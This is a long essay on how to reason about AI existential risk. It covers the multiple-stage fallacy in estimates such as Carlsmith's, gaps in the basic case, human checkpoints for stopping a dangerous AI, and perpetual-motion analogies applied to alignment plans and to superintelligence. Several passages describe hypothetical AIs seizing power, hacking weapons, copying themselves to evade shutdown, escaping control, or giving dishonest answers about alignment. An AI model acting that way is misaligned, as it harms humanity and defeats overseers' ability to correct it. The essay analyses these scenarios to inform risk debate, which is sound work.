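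Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes. They forget to ask how likely each stage is given that all the earlier ones happened, and even when they remember, they don't adjust their estimates enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can't give more than 53% to an event with six stages, or 28% to one with twelve.

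A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage while a weak one has a 10% chance. Before the race begins, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate has a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance of passing all six, and a weak one almost never does, so the correct answer is about 27%. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong and has about an 81% chance of passing the other two.

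The model doesn't show that Silver should have started at 27%. He may have been right to think the nomination unlikely beforehand, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out. His mistake was to imply that a candidate who had already surprised everyone four times would have only an even chance at each of the last two stages.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, raised the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave the three premises of the shorter version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspected that even this was too low because he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy. He also expected some catastrophes that wouldn't fit the premises. But Carlsmith got about 5% by multiplying the same three premises, so the number of stages can't explain the difference. Soares himself says that a gap this large must come from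 disagreements about AI.

The largest disagreement is over the last premise, that dangerous AIs in use would go on to disempower humanity. Soares's figure for it is nearly five times Carlsmith's. In his replies, Carlsmith says that sudden takeover scenarios are harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. According to a summary of his answer, Soares thinks those three, together with direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics, are easily enough. So they partly disagree about how many routes there are within this one step, and evidence about particular mechanisms could bring them closer.

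### Multiplying too much and too little

Some readers objected to calling this way of reasoning a fallacy. When an outcome needs several things to happen, multiplying their conditional probabilities is correct. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy was dividing an event into stages or making the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Another comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered its best forecasters using stages all the time.

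Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that someone frozen after death will later be revived. In a reply that appears in *the multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman said that all his probabilities already assumed that nothing had gone wrong earlier. A commenter defending Yudkowsky answered that this is very hard to do properly with about 30 steps. If the early steps go well, cryonics has probably become popular, and people are then more likely to develop the technology for revival too. Kaufman may therefore have raised his later probabilities to account for earlier successes, but not by enough.

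People can also err by not multiplying probabilities. Psychologists have run experiments on the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. Carlsmith similarly says that squeezing many requirements into a few premises can hide how much has to be true for an argument to hold.

Both charges came up in a 2026 exchange about the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligent agents. If somebody did, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would keep them from being catastrophically misaligned, meaning that they wouldn't have goals that set them disastrously against people. If that failed, he gave a 70% chance that researchers would find a better method, then a 60% chance that people would see a near miss and shut the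 AIs down, and finally a 20% chance that the AIs couldn't defeat humanity anyway. Disaster needs all five to go wrong, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. (He called a risk of that size insane and urged people to work on reducing it.)

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also go wrong by forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that saying so isn't enough. Harms objected most to the remark that many steps are uncertain if you take "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by what usually happens in similar cases. He showed that the same habit can produce pessimism. Someone who assumes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence each year,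 because that sounds reasonable for any single year, will calculate a 63% chance of disaster within a century.

The two alignment stages are the ones to check first, because together they divide the risk by eleven. If ordinary training has failed badly, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, which makes the better methods more likely to fail too. He may have allowed for this when he chose his second 70%. If he didn't, and the right figure is 50%, his total would rise to 4.3%.

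Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit some horrific act, a single rogue AI might hold humanity hostage even if most AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose out to AIs without any sudden attack. Bentham's Bulldog had considered deliberate misuse separately and put it at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Quoting the 2.6% as his estimate for all danger from AI therefore leaves out the larger risk.

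### Gaps in the steps

Assigning probabilities to premises is little use if it isn't clear what a premise means or whether it supports the next one. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the case to three steps: superhuman AIs will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and the future will then very likely be bad. Grace looks for gaps in these steps and acknowledges that others may be able to fill them. In Pollock's terms, most of her objections undercut the argument rather than rebut its conclusion.

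One gap is that "goal-directed" can mean different things. Businesses want AIs that can work towards a goal without constant instructions, but the second step needs AIs that take every effective opportunity to reach their goal, since those are the ones that would want to control everything. Grace imagines a range of thermostats, from an ordinary one to one that would build "a vast mining empire" to keep a room at 68 degrees. Customers would probably prefer something much less extreme than the latter, so commercial pressure may not produce AIs of the kind the second step needs.

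Another gap is how closely an AI's values must match ours. People's values already differ, so a small difference needn't be a disaster. Some people argue that leaving just one thing, such as boredom, out of an AI's values would ruin the future. Grace replies that a human face also looks wrong without a nose, but programs trained on pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters, which is useful because it gives people something to watch for. If AIs are goal-directed only in the weaker sense, some will make plans to increase Walmart's profits, but they won't invent ways to control everyone's brains for Walmart's sake. In another scenario, most demand is for programs that turn one thing into another, such as a description into an image, and few AIs try to bring about outcomes. That scenario fits 2026 less well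 than 2022, since companies now build agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but the Walmart scenario could still turn out to be right.

In one of the pictures, AIs care about what we trained them to care about "as far as we can tell". We wouldn't learn much even if this came true, because training could make good and bad AIs look the same, as with the friendly behaviour that Barnett and colleagues discuss.

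Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a related objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions their paper as one of the few scholarly ones to develop a case against the warnings. Müller and Cannon think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that AI may become so intelligent that we lose control of it. They say this requires general intelligence of the kind people have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. The other premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. That is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end, but less so for a mind that can question its ends. If the premises use "intelligence" in different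 senses, both could be true and the conclusion still wouldn't follow. Müller and Cannon claim only that this argument for the danger is unsound, not that AI is safe.

But an AI might be able to question its goals and still keep them. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win. He also avoids most of the ambiguity by saying which abilities he means, and his first premise requires only that AIs excel at certain tasks, plan, and understand power. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore works best against versions of the argument that leave "intelligence" undefined. To use it against Carlsmith, a critic would have to show that an AI with the abilities he lists would probably also give up a harmful goal.

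### Checkpoints

If a disaster has to pass through several stages, people may be able to stop it at any of them. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI was trying to wipe them out, and then switch it off. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it. Others have pointed out that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated.

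Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into a single argument. A dangerous superintelligence could threaten us only after passing several checkpoints: people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, let it access terrible weapons, and fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the disaster.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after someone has built a superintelligence are weak. The superintelligence could make money by trading, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build it, but that requires people to recognise a dangerous AI in advance and agree not to make it. AIs have gained abilities that their developers didn't predict, and when an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause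 in AI development, no leading company joined.

Their case against the later checkpoints starts from a definition of superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything. That definition has the same weakness as thezvi's "sufficiently intelligent" system, since it leaves open whether people could stop the more limited AIs that would probably come first. One refusal to pause, before any disaster, is also weak evidence of how people would behave after a serious accident. Carlsmith expects failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But he thinks this might not be enough if AI improves very quickly or competition puts cautious developers at too great a disadvantage.

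The argument is also weaker than it seems, because people who can stop something won't necessarily do so. As with Ball's obstacles to a takeover, it matters whether the checkpoints are independent. If people had a 50% chance of stopping the AI at each of five independent checkpoints, it would get past them all only about 3% of the time. But if the checkpoints all succeeded or failed together, because the same commercial pressure affected each one, the AI would get past them all half the time.

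### One line of reasoning or several perspectives

Holden Karnofsky's *Sequence Thinking vs. Cluster Thinking* (2014) distinguishes two ways of reaching a decision. In *sequence thinking*, someone breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows from the guesses together. In *cluster thinking*, someone looks at the question from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against one another, giving little weight to any perspective that seems unreliable, however dramatic its conclusion.

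A refuted step weakens a conclusion much more in sequence thinking than in cluster thinking. If the third of six steps fails, the conclusion loses its support, and the thinker has to build another argument or give the conclusion up. A cluster thinker who learns that one perspective was mistaken gives it less weight and relies on the rest, as Chappell did when he averaged several approaches to the risk of a global catastrophe. This protects her from being persuaded by one long argument with a hidden mistake. But it also makes it harder to see how much she has conceded, and if her perspectives all depend on the same assumption, she has fewer independent ones than she thinks.

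Disputes about AI can go wrong because one side presents its case as a chain of steps but believes it for many separate reasons. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the argument to be laid out as premises and a conclusion, Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He supplied five premises but said that people's real reason for expecting disaster is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence". A critic who refutes one of his premises may therefore find that nobody's confidence depended on it.

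### Deleting a premise

To test whether an argument is a chain or a set of independent routes, one can assume that a premise is false and estimate the chance that the conclusion is still true by any route. That chance falls almost to zero if the argument is a pure chain, but most of it remains if the routes are independent. For example, ruling out a blocked spillway lowered the chance of losing the dam only from about 5% to 3%.

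Carlsmith gave enough figures to estimate this roughly. If we add 1.5 percentage points for catastrophes outside his premises, his original total was about 6.6%. He thought there was about a 95% chance that at least one premise was false, so the risk in those cases was 1.5% divided by 95%, or about 1.6%. Learning that some premise was false would therefore have removed about three quarters of his estimate, which fits his remark that he would then feel much less worried. So his argument is mostly a chain of steps, though catastrophe could also happen in a few other ways.

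Critics often show only that a premise lacks support, which isn't enough to rule it out. For example, if Thorstad's challenges to the theorems about power-seeking succeed, the probabilities of Carlsmith's third and fourth premises would fall, but not to zero if we have other reasons to expect AIs to seek power.

Deleting premises one at a time can also make an argument look sturdier than it is. Removing any one of the saboteur's ten plans changed very little, but removing the key they all required ended the danger. So it helps to also delete whatever several premises have in common. One of Bensinger's supporting claims is that even the most careful developers will struggle to build a very capable AI with no incentive to seize power. He says the danger would remain if this were false, because sooner or later somebody careless would run a very capable AI without the safeguards. But his last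 premise is that no breakthrough in alignment or international coordination will come in time, and he states the main premises about AI's dangers only for a world without such breakthroughs. If the last premise is false, his argument no longer gives us a reason to expect disaster.

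## Perpetual motion and the test of when a principle overrides a design

A critic who finds something that every route to a disaster requires can answer all the routes at once, including those nobody has described. Physicists do this with plans for perpetual-motion machines, which would run forever and do useful work without any supply of energy. They reject the plans without looking for the mistake, and hardly anyone thinks this is unfair. People on several sides of the dispute about AI have compared their opponents to the inventors of such machines. Whether the comparison works depends on why physicists are justified in rejecting the plans without finding the mistake.

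### An overbalanced wheel

In the twelfth century the Indian mathematician Bhaskara described a wheel that was supposed to keep itself turning. In one common version, weights hang on hinged bars around the rim. The bars swing outwards on the descending side and fold inwards on the rising side. A weight far from the axle turns the wheel more strongly than one close to it, so the descending weights should always have the greater turning effect.

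When a weight of mass *m* on the wheel moves from height *h*₁ to height *h*₂, gravity does work *mg*(*h*₁ − *h*₂) on it, whatever path it takes, where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A 1-kilogram weight that descends 2 metres gives up 19.6 joules, and raising it again takes 19.6 joules, however far out it hangs on either side. After a full turn, each of the twelve weights is back at its starting height, so gravity has done no net work on any of them. Friction takes some energy on every turn, so the wheel slows down and stops.

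The longer arms don't help because fewer weights hang on them at any one time. The turning effect of a weight is its force multiplied by its horizontal distance from the axle. If four equal weights hang 0.9 metres out on one side and six hang 0.6 metres out on the other, the two sides balance.

An inventor can still keep a sceptic arguing over details for a long time. In *Shell games* (2022), the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, imagines such a conversation. The inventor says that the wheel's momentum flips the bars outwards, and the sceptic points out that this uses up the wheel's energy. The inventor decides to slide the weights sideways instead, which takes almost no work, and to lock them in place. But then something has to push them back in, and by that time the push is uphill. The inventor adds a ramp to lift them, and the sceptic replies that the ramp also pushes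 back on the wheel. With each answer, the inventor moves the missing work to a part the sceptic hasn't asked about yet. Someone who knows that gravity does no net work over a full turn can reject the design without examining each part.

### Sums of zeros

In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls that when he was sixteen, he knew a man from an online mailing list, "Mr. L", who had designed a spaceship drive meant to push the ship forwards without throwing anything out behind it. Small masses ran around the inside of a ring, speeding up at the top and slowing down at the bottom, so they moved faster on the right side than on the left. Faster masses press outwards harder, so the ring was supposed to move to the right.

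The flaw is that whatever speeds the masses up and slows them down receives an equal push the other way. Mr. L said he knew that and had designed "compensators" to stop the forces from cancelling exactly. His spreadsheet showed a net thrust, but he wouldn't share it because the compensators were his trade secret.

Yudkowsky explains how we can know that a spreadsheet we haven't seen contains an error. Conservation of momentum (mass multiplied by velocity) holds for every known interaction between particles, whereas "All swans are white" is a generalisation about whole swans. If a machine works by *n* interactions that change the total momentum by Δ₁, Δ₂, … Δₙ, the overall change is their sum. Every term is zero, so the sum is zero, however many interactions there are and whatever their order. A spreadsheet based on ordinary physics can therefore show a net thrust only if Mr. L made a bookkeeping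 mistake.

A rule like this, which limits a whole system because every part obeys it, is a *local constraint*. The second law of thermodynamics is another example, though it isn't a conservation law. It implies that entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls in a closed system. If no step in a machine's operation lowers the total entropy, the whole operation can't lower it either, because the changes are all zero or positive and so is their sum.

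Yudkowsky distinguishes Mr. L's claim from a claim to have discovered new physics. An experiment could conceivably show that momentum isn't conserved for spaceships of one exact shade of green, though this is very unlikely. Mr. L instead claimed to have combined ordinary parts into something that breaks a rule they all obey, which is a mathematical mistake.

So if Mr. L had succeeded, at least one of his interactions would have changed the total momentum, and he could have said which one. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is a bad sign when an inventor starts with the wheels and gears. An inventor who understood the difficulty would start with the one step that overcomes it.

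His other example comes from a 1997 email by Carl Feynman. People used to ask Carl's father, the physicist Richard Feynman, whether perpetual-motion machines were good investments. One machine was supposed to generate electricity from heat in the air. Its makers had built half of it, and that half worked as far as they could test it. Father and son went through the complicated plans and found, in the unbuilt half, a "heat exchanger" that was supposed to take in warm freon and cool air and give out hot freon and cold air. Heat doesn't flow from cold to hot unless something does work to move it.

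### Trusting the principle before anyone finds the flaw

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion, or for doubling the cube, trisecting an angle or squaring the circle. Nobody had yet proved the three geometric constructions impossible with a ruler and compass (Pierre Wantzel did so for the first two in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann for the third in 1882). Physicists didn't state the general law of conservation of energy until the 1840s. The academicians relied on the mechanics of their time and a long run of failed attempts, and they were right about all four. But experts have also dismissed things that later worked, so this success doesn't justify every refusal.

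The US Patent Office doesn't normally ask for a working model, but it can demand one from anyone who claims perpetual motion, which gives the inventor one way to prove the Office wrong. The best-known court case is *Newman v. Quigg* (1989). Joseph Newman had applied to patent a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. The trial court asked a former head of the Patent Office to review the evidence, and he found it overwhelmingly in Newman's favour. The court then had the National Bureau of Standards test the machine, and in every test it put out less energy than it took in. The appeals court upheld the refusal of a patent. Despite his experience, the reviewer was misled by the details, and he would have been right if he had simply trusted conservation of energy.

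Maxwell's demon was a much harder case. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber gets hotter and the other colder, apparently without any work, and an engine could then run on the temperature difference. This seems to break the second law, but it isn't obvious which step is at fault.

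In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box and checks which side the molecule is on. The molecule then pushes the partition to the end of the box like a piston. This can yield up to *kT* ln 2 of work, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the demon can repeat the process indefinitely. Szilard argued that checking where the molecule is must produce enough entropy to preserve the second law.

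In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat. Charles Bennett used this in 1982 to give a different answer from Szilard's. He argued that the demon can in principle check the molecule without expending energy, but that it has to erase its record of the result before it can start again, and erasing the record takes at least as much energy as the demon gained.

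So physicists took 115 years to arrive at the explanation that most of them now accept, and they relied on a different one along the way. Some philosophers of physics, notably John Norton, reject the current one too. Hardly any physicists concluded in the meantime that someone could build an engine this way. The second law had held up in steam engines, chemistry and everywhere else they had tested it, and their failure to explain one imaginary device was weak evidence by comparison. Maxwell only wanted to show that the law is statistical, meaning it can fail briefly for a few molecules but not for a roomful of gas.

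### When a principle can overrule a design

The physicist can reject a machine without finding its flaw because four conditions hold:

1. Every part obeys the constraint, without exception.
2. If every part obeys it, the whole must obey it too.
3. The result that the inventor promises would break it.
4. The inventor relies only on known physics and on the parts in the plans, and nothing comes in from outside.

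All four conditions hold for Bhaskara's wheel, but each can fail. In the fable that gave Yudkowsky's essay its title, some mice decide to hang a bell on the cat, and an old mouse asks who will do it. In Yudkowsky's continuation, the old mouse explains that attaching the bell would take about five seconds, while the cat kills any nearby mouse within half a second. That is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't meet the first condition, because it only summarises what the cat has done so far and a sleeping cat might be an exception.

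The second condition fails for many ordinary properties. A brain can play chess, although no single neuron can. Even for conservation of momentum, the step from the parts to the whole needs its own argument. In 2003 the physicist Jack Wisdom calculated that a body in curved space could move itself very slightly by repeatedly changing shape, although each of its interactions conserves momentum. The effect is impossible in flat space and far too small to propel a spaceship.

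The third condition fails if the claim made for a design is weaker than it sounds. Conservation of energy rules out getting work without a source of energy, but it doesn't rule out endless motion, and the Earth has been going around the Sun for more than four billion years.

Creationists who say that evolution breaks the second law of thermodynamics forget the fourth condition. Living things can become more orderly because the Earth receives sunlight and gives off heat. Carl Feynman's email, which he says relies on childhood memories he hasn't checked, contains a cruder example. At a public demonstration around 1970, his father found an electric cord running from the back of a perpetual-motion machine to the wall. He unplugged it, the inventor pressed a button, and the machine exploded. His father also thought that machines supposedly running on unknown physics deserved more serious investigation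 than the rest, since someone might conceivably find a new source of energy. Their inventors deny that the known laws are complete, so critics can't refute them just by citing those laws and have to look at the evidence.

### The authors of alignment plans as the inventor

*Cat-Belling Problems* compares Mr. L to people who write alignment plans, which are proposals for giving a powerful AI aims that people can live with. Yudkowsky says he looks bored when people explain their plans to him because they describe many parts without saying which one overcomes the main difficulty. In the fable's continuation, the young mouse is asked about the cat's speed and answers by describing glow-in-the-dark paint for the collar.

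Yudkowsky gives the example of debate, in which AIs argue in front of human judges about whether a proposal is safe. At a conference, he asked Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and DeepMind, what would happen if the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Debate obviously wouldn't work if the judges decided by flipping coins, so Yudkowsky asked what property they need, beyond being free of systematic bias, that coin flips lack. Irving said it was a good question and that he might have to get back to him.

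Shared mistakes make a majority less reliable. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and adding more judges doesn't help.

If judges decide by flipping coins, their verdicts have nothing to do with the truth, and no way of combining them can reveal it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking people who have never seen the Emperor of China to guess the length of his nose. But real judges know something, and their verdicts depend partly on whether an argument is good, so the constraint on coin-flipping judges doesn't hold for the parts of an actual debate. People would have to test real judges to find out whether they are good enough.

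One commenter on the essay answers that judges need discernment, patience and a habit of looking for ways things could go wrong, though nobody knows how to measure these. The same commenter says that human researchers would also have to judge one another's plans, so poor judgement is a problem for every approach, not just debate, but still doubts for other reasons that debate will work. Another points out that mathematicians mostly settle questions by examining arguments, and that this works fairly well. Yudkowsky cites, among other evidence, an essay contest about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He says every prize went to an essay that argued for later dates or lower risks. Because this is a single contest, it shows only that judges can sometimes be wrong together.

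Yudkowsky also criticises plans to build more capable AIs first and then use them to solve alignment. Developers can easily check whether an AI is becoming more capable, but he says nobody has publicly proposed a way to check whether its answers about alignment are honest or correct. He compares this missing check to the heat exchanger in the unbuilt half of the machine. Feynman knew a law that the heat exchanger broke, so he could say it was impossible. Yudkowsky can fairly ask what the check would be, but he can say only that nobody has described one.

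tsvibt makes a more limited use of the comparison, as a source of questions. Some plans consist of many weak parts, each apparently too simple to be dangerous, that together are supposed to transform the world. He accepts that a system can be stronger than its parts. But if the whole system works out how to change the world, the weakness of its parts doesn't show that it will change the world in a good way, and its designers have to explain where that work happens. Similarly, if an AI is to do something very new, it must at some point gain an understanding it didn't have before. If it does so during training, the designers have to explain how a supposedly harmless training process found that understanding. If it does so later, while in use, they have to explain why its aims would stay the same as it learned.

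He admits that a good plan might have no fixed answers to such questions. A building can stand safely even if where people put the furniture changes which beams bear the load. A later reviewer of his post liked the analogy but added that an analogy "by itself proves little" and that any particular plan might not have the fault. That seems right, since the questions help people find a gap but don't show in advance that there is one.

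### Whether the sceptic has to name the rule first

One commenter on *Cat-Belling Problems* proposed that critics may ask Yudkowsky's question only if they can name an *invariant*, a quantity or fact that stays the same at every step. They may then ask which step changes it.

Another commenter thought this was too narrow. The second law of thermodynamics isn't a conservation law, since entropy can rise, but it still makes sense to ask the inventor of a heat engine exactly where entropy falls. The commenter suggested any set of local constraints would work, as long as someone can show that a solution must violate at least one of them. A third commenter thought the first could just add quantities that only move in one direction.

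But if people may call anything an invariant, the condition rules out very little. The mice could say that their invariant is "there is no bell on the cat", which restates the problem. A commenter also pointed out that the mice have ways to avoid the old mouse's difficulty. They could build a trap that puts the bell on the cat with no mouse present, or persuade the cat's owners to do it. Neither plan has a step at which a mouse must survive five seconds beside the cat.

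Yudkowsky himself warns that demanding a single decisive step can be unfair. He imagines the prosecution at the Scopes trial, the 1925 case about teaching evolution in Tennessee, asking exactly when a monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. No single birth was decisive, because many small changes added up. A sceptic who insists on being shown a decisive birth will therefore reject a true theory.

This case differs from Mr. L's drive in how the steps add up. A species can change a great deal even if every child closely resembles its parents, because many small changes can make a large one, whereas the steps in the drive each contribute zero and so add up to zero. Before demanding to be shown the one step that makes the difference, a critic should be able to say why small contributions from many steps wouldn't be enough.

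Critics can sometimes do this outside physics. Computer scientists have long tried to settle whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that a proof can't settle the question if all its steps would still hold no matter what extra source of answers computers could consult. A reviewer of a claimed proof can therefore check whether any step fails when computers have such a source. If none does, the reviewer knows the proof is wrong without having to find the error.

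The main objection to using perpetual motion against alignment plans is that nobody has shown anything similar about alignment. One commenter proposed an "unestablished law" that neural networks (the kind of program behind most current AI) tend to pursue substitutes for what their makers want, but this is only a tendency, so a particular network might be an exception. Yudkowsky's 2021 draft was supposed to list the cat-belling problems in AI and explain why each was a central difficulty, but he gave up on the explanations after several attempts and posted only the list. A reader would need those explanations to treat an alignment plan like a reactionless drive. His question is still a good way to find out whether a plan's author has thought about the main difficulty, and a poor answer should lower our confidence in the plan. But without the explanations, the question can't justify rejecting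 every plan unread.

### Alignment as a whole, and permanent control

*AI Alignment is the 21st Century's Version of Perpetual Motion* goes further and compares the whole field to the perpetual motion inventors. It argues that alignment requires a computer we can trust to behave like a morally good person. On this view, people are good because they have grown up and lived as human beings, and nobody can reduce that to numbers in a computer. It concludes that the goal is as impossible as a square circle, however much progress researchers seem to make.

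The essay is right that steady improvement doesn't prove that a goal is reachable. Someone who reduces the friction in Bhaskara's wheel makes it spin longer each time without getting any closer to a machine that does work without a source of energy. But to show that alignment is like this, the essay would need to identify a constraint that no computer can get around. "A computer cannot run human morality because it is not a human" comes close to assuming the conclusion. No number in a neural network is morally good, but that doesn't show that the network can't behave well, since people can behave well even though no neuron is morally good. The essay may also set the goal too high, since an AI could be safe to use without having the character of a good person. A footnote mentions more specific obstacles, such as specifying human preferences for new situations and preventing an AI from exploiting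 flaws in how its makers reward it. These may be very hard to overcome, but the essay describes the second as only "maybe not possible in principle".

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control advanced AI, said in 2024 that people who believe AI can be kept under control forever are promising a "perpetual safety device". Future AIs would keep learning and rewriting themselves, and each new version would have to be as safe as the last.

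If every new version has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, one will almost certainly escape eventually, as with the constant yearly risk in Harms's example. The risk is like friction, which takes some energy on every turn. But it need not stay at 1%. If it halves with each version, the total risk over all future versions is less than 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. To turn the comparison into a proof, someone would have to show that the risk can't fall fast enough. The comparison also fails because control needn't be a closed system. A clock can run for centuries if people keep winding and repairing it, and people might be able to monitor and correct an AI similarly. Conservation of energy doesn't help answer the serious question of whether they could still do so if the AI became far more intelligent than they are.

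### Superintelligence as the machine

The comparison can also be used against people who expect superintelligence. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), the computer scientist Neil Lawrence imagines carmakers in 1925 investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether companies spending billions on superintelligence are doing the same thing today. He specifies that his target is the runaway version, a "superintelligence singularity". He expects AI to change the world as much as the car did, but he has "no doubt" that the promise of superintelligence is as silly as that of perpetual motion.

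Lawrence (2025) looks for the missing law in the link between information and heat that Maxwell's demon revealed. *The Inaccessible Game* defines an abstract system of variables and adds up the entropy of each one, meaning how uncertain its value is. Lawrence assumes that the system is isolated from outside observation, and under some further requirements this sum stays constant. For example, two fair coins that always match have one bit of entropy each, but their joint entropy is also only one bit, because knowing one coin tells you the other. If the coins gradually become independent, their joint entropy rises to two bits, while the sum of their separate entropies stays at two. Lawrence assumes that the system changes so as to raise the joint entropy as quickly as this constraint allows, and shows that the resulting mathematics resembles a framework physicists use for systems that lose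 energy.

This is a constraint, but Lawrence postulates it for a game and doesn't derive it from anything about AI. An AI in use also takes in data and electricity, and its makers can buy it more chips, so it isn't isolated and the fourth condition fails. Lawrence says the work is a long way from its destination and that he is "pretty sure" he has made mistakes. The game doesn't yet support his confidence that superintelligence is a silly idea, so that confidence must come from somewhere else. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* asks whether anyone has a proof that rules out AI that repeatedly improves itself, as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. It suggests looking for one in mathematics, computability and physics.

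Some of the limits people have found there are real. For example, if the time needed to find an exact solution doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But superintelligence might not have to break these limits. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that people who infer from them that AI will be weak ignore the extra resources an AI could use and the large benefits that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. An AI doesn't have to solve enormous problems perfectly to beat people, so the third condition fails.

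Physical limits on how efficiently a computer can use energy make a better argument against some scenarios. After a discussion of such limits under *contra yudkowsky on ai doom*, a commenter concluded that anyone who claims an AI could suddenly improve itself more than a hundredfold on the hardware it was trained on must answer this objection before the claim is considered. This is a sensible use of the limits because the hardware is fixed. The objection is much weaker against an AI that can get more hardware, since it could use more energy instead of using energy more efficiently.

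If superintelligence were impossible, every doom scenario that depends on it would fail too. A critic could also ask whoever proposes a scenario, as the old mouse did, which step overcomes the main obstacle. This is a fair way to discuss a single mechanism. The commenter who said that a nanomachine can't form bonds that take more energy than it can store was appealing to conservation of energy, and the argument works for a machine that has only its stored energy. It doesn't apply to a machine that gets energy from sunlight or surrounding chemicals, as bacteria do, or to an AI that never uses nanomachines. To reject all doom scenarios unread, a critic would need a constraint on every way an AI could cause a disaster, and nobody has one.

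Human beings descend from much less intelligent animals, so it can't be a general law of nature that nothing can create something more intelligent than itself. Sceptics sometimes make this claim, which sounds like a conservation law. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, argues that even if an intelligence explosion (an AI's runaway improvement of itself) is impossible, no one should accept an invalid argument for that conclusion.

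### Counting arguments that prove too much

Some people try to reject a design by counting possibilities instead of examining it. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* begins with creationists who calculate that very few of the possible proteins would do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. Some put the chance at one in 10⁷⁷ or even one in 10¹⁵⁰. The calculation assumes that evolution picks proteins at random, but natural selection keeps whatever works, and useful proteins often resemble one another. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is far easier than making either from scratch.

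A combination lock shows the size of the mistake. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, so guessing at random is hopeless. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, anyone can open the lock in at most a hundred tries. The number of combinations is the same, but the clicks let someone use a partly correct answer to find the rest.

Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning it would take an impossible amount of computing. They say that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that a similar argument would rule out phone autocorrect, which also has far too many possibilities to check one by one. The same test is useful for any claim of impossibility. If an argument would also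 rule out something that exists, it has a false premise or invalid reasoning, even if nobody has found the mistake. Conservation of energy passes this test because nothing people have built or observed violates it.

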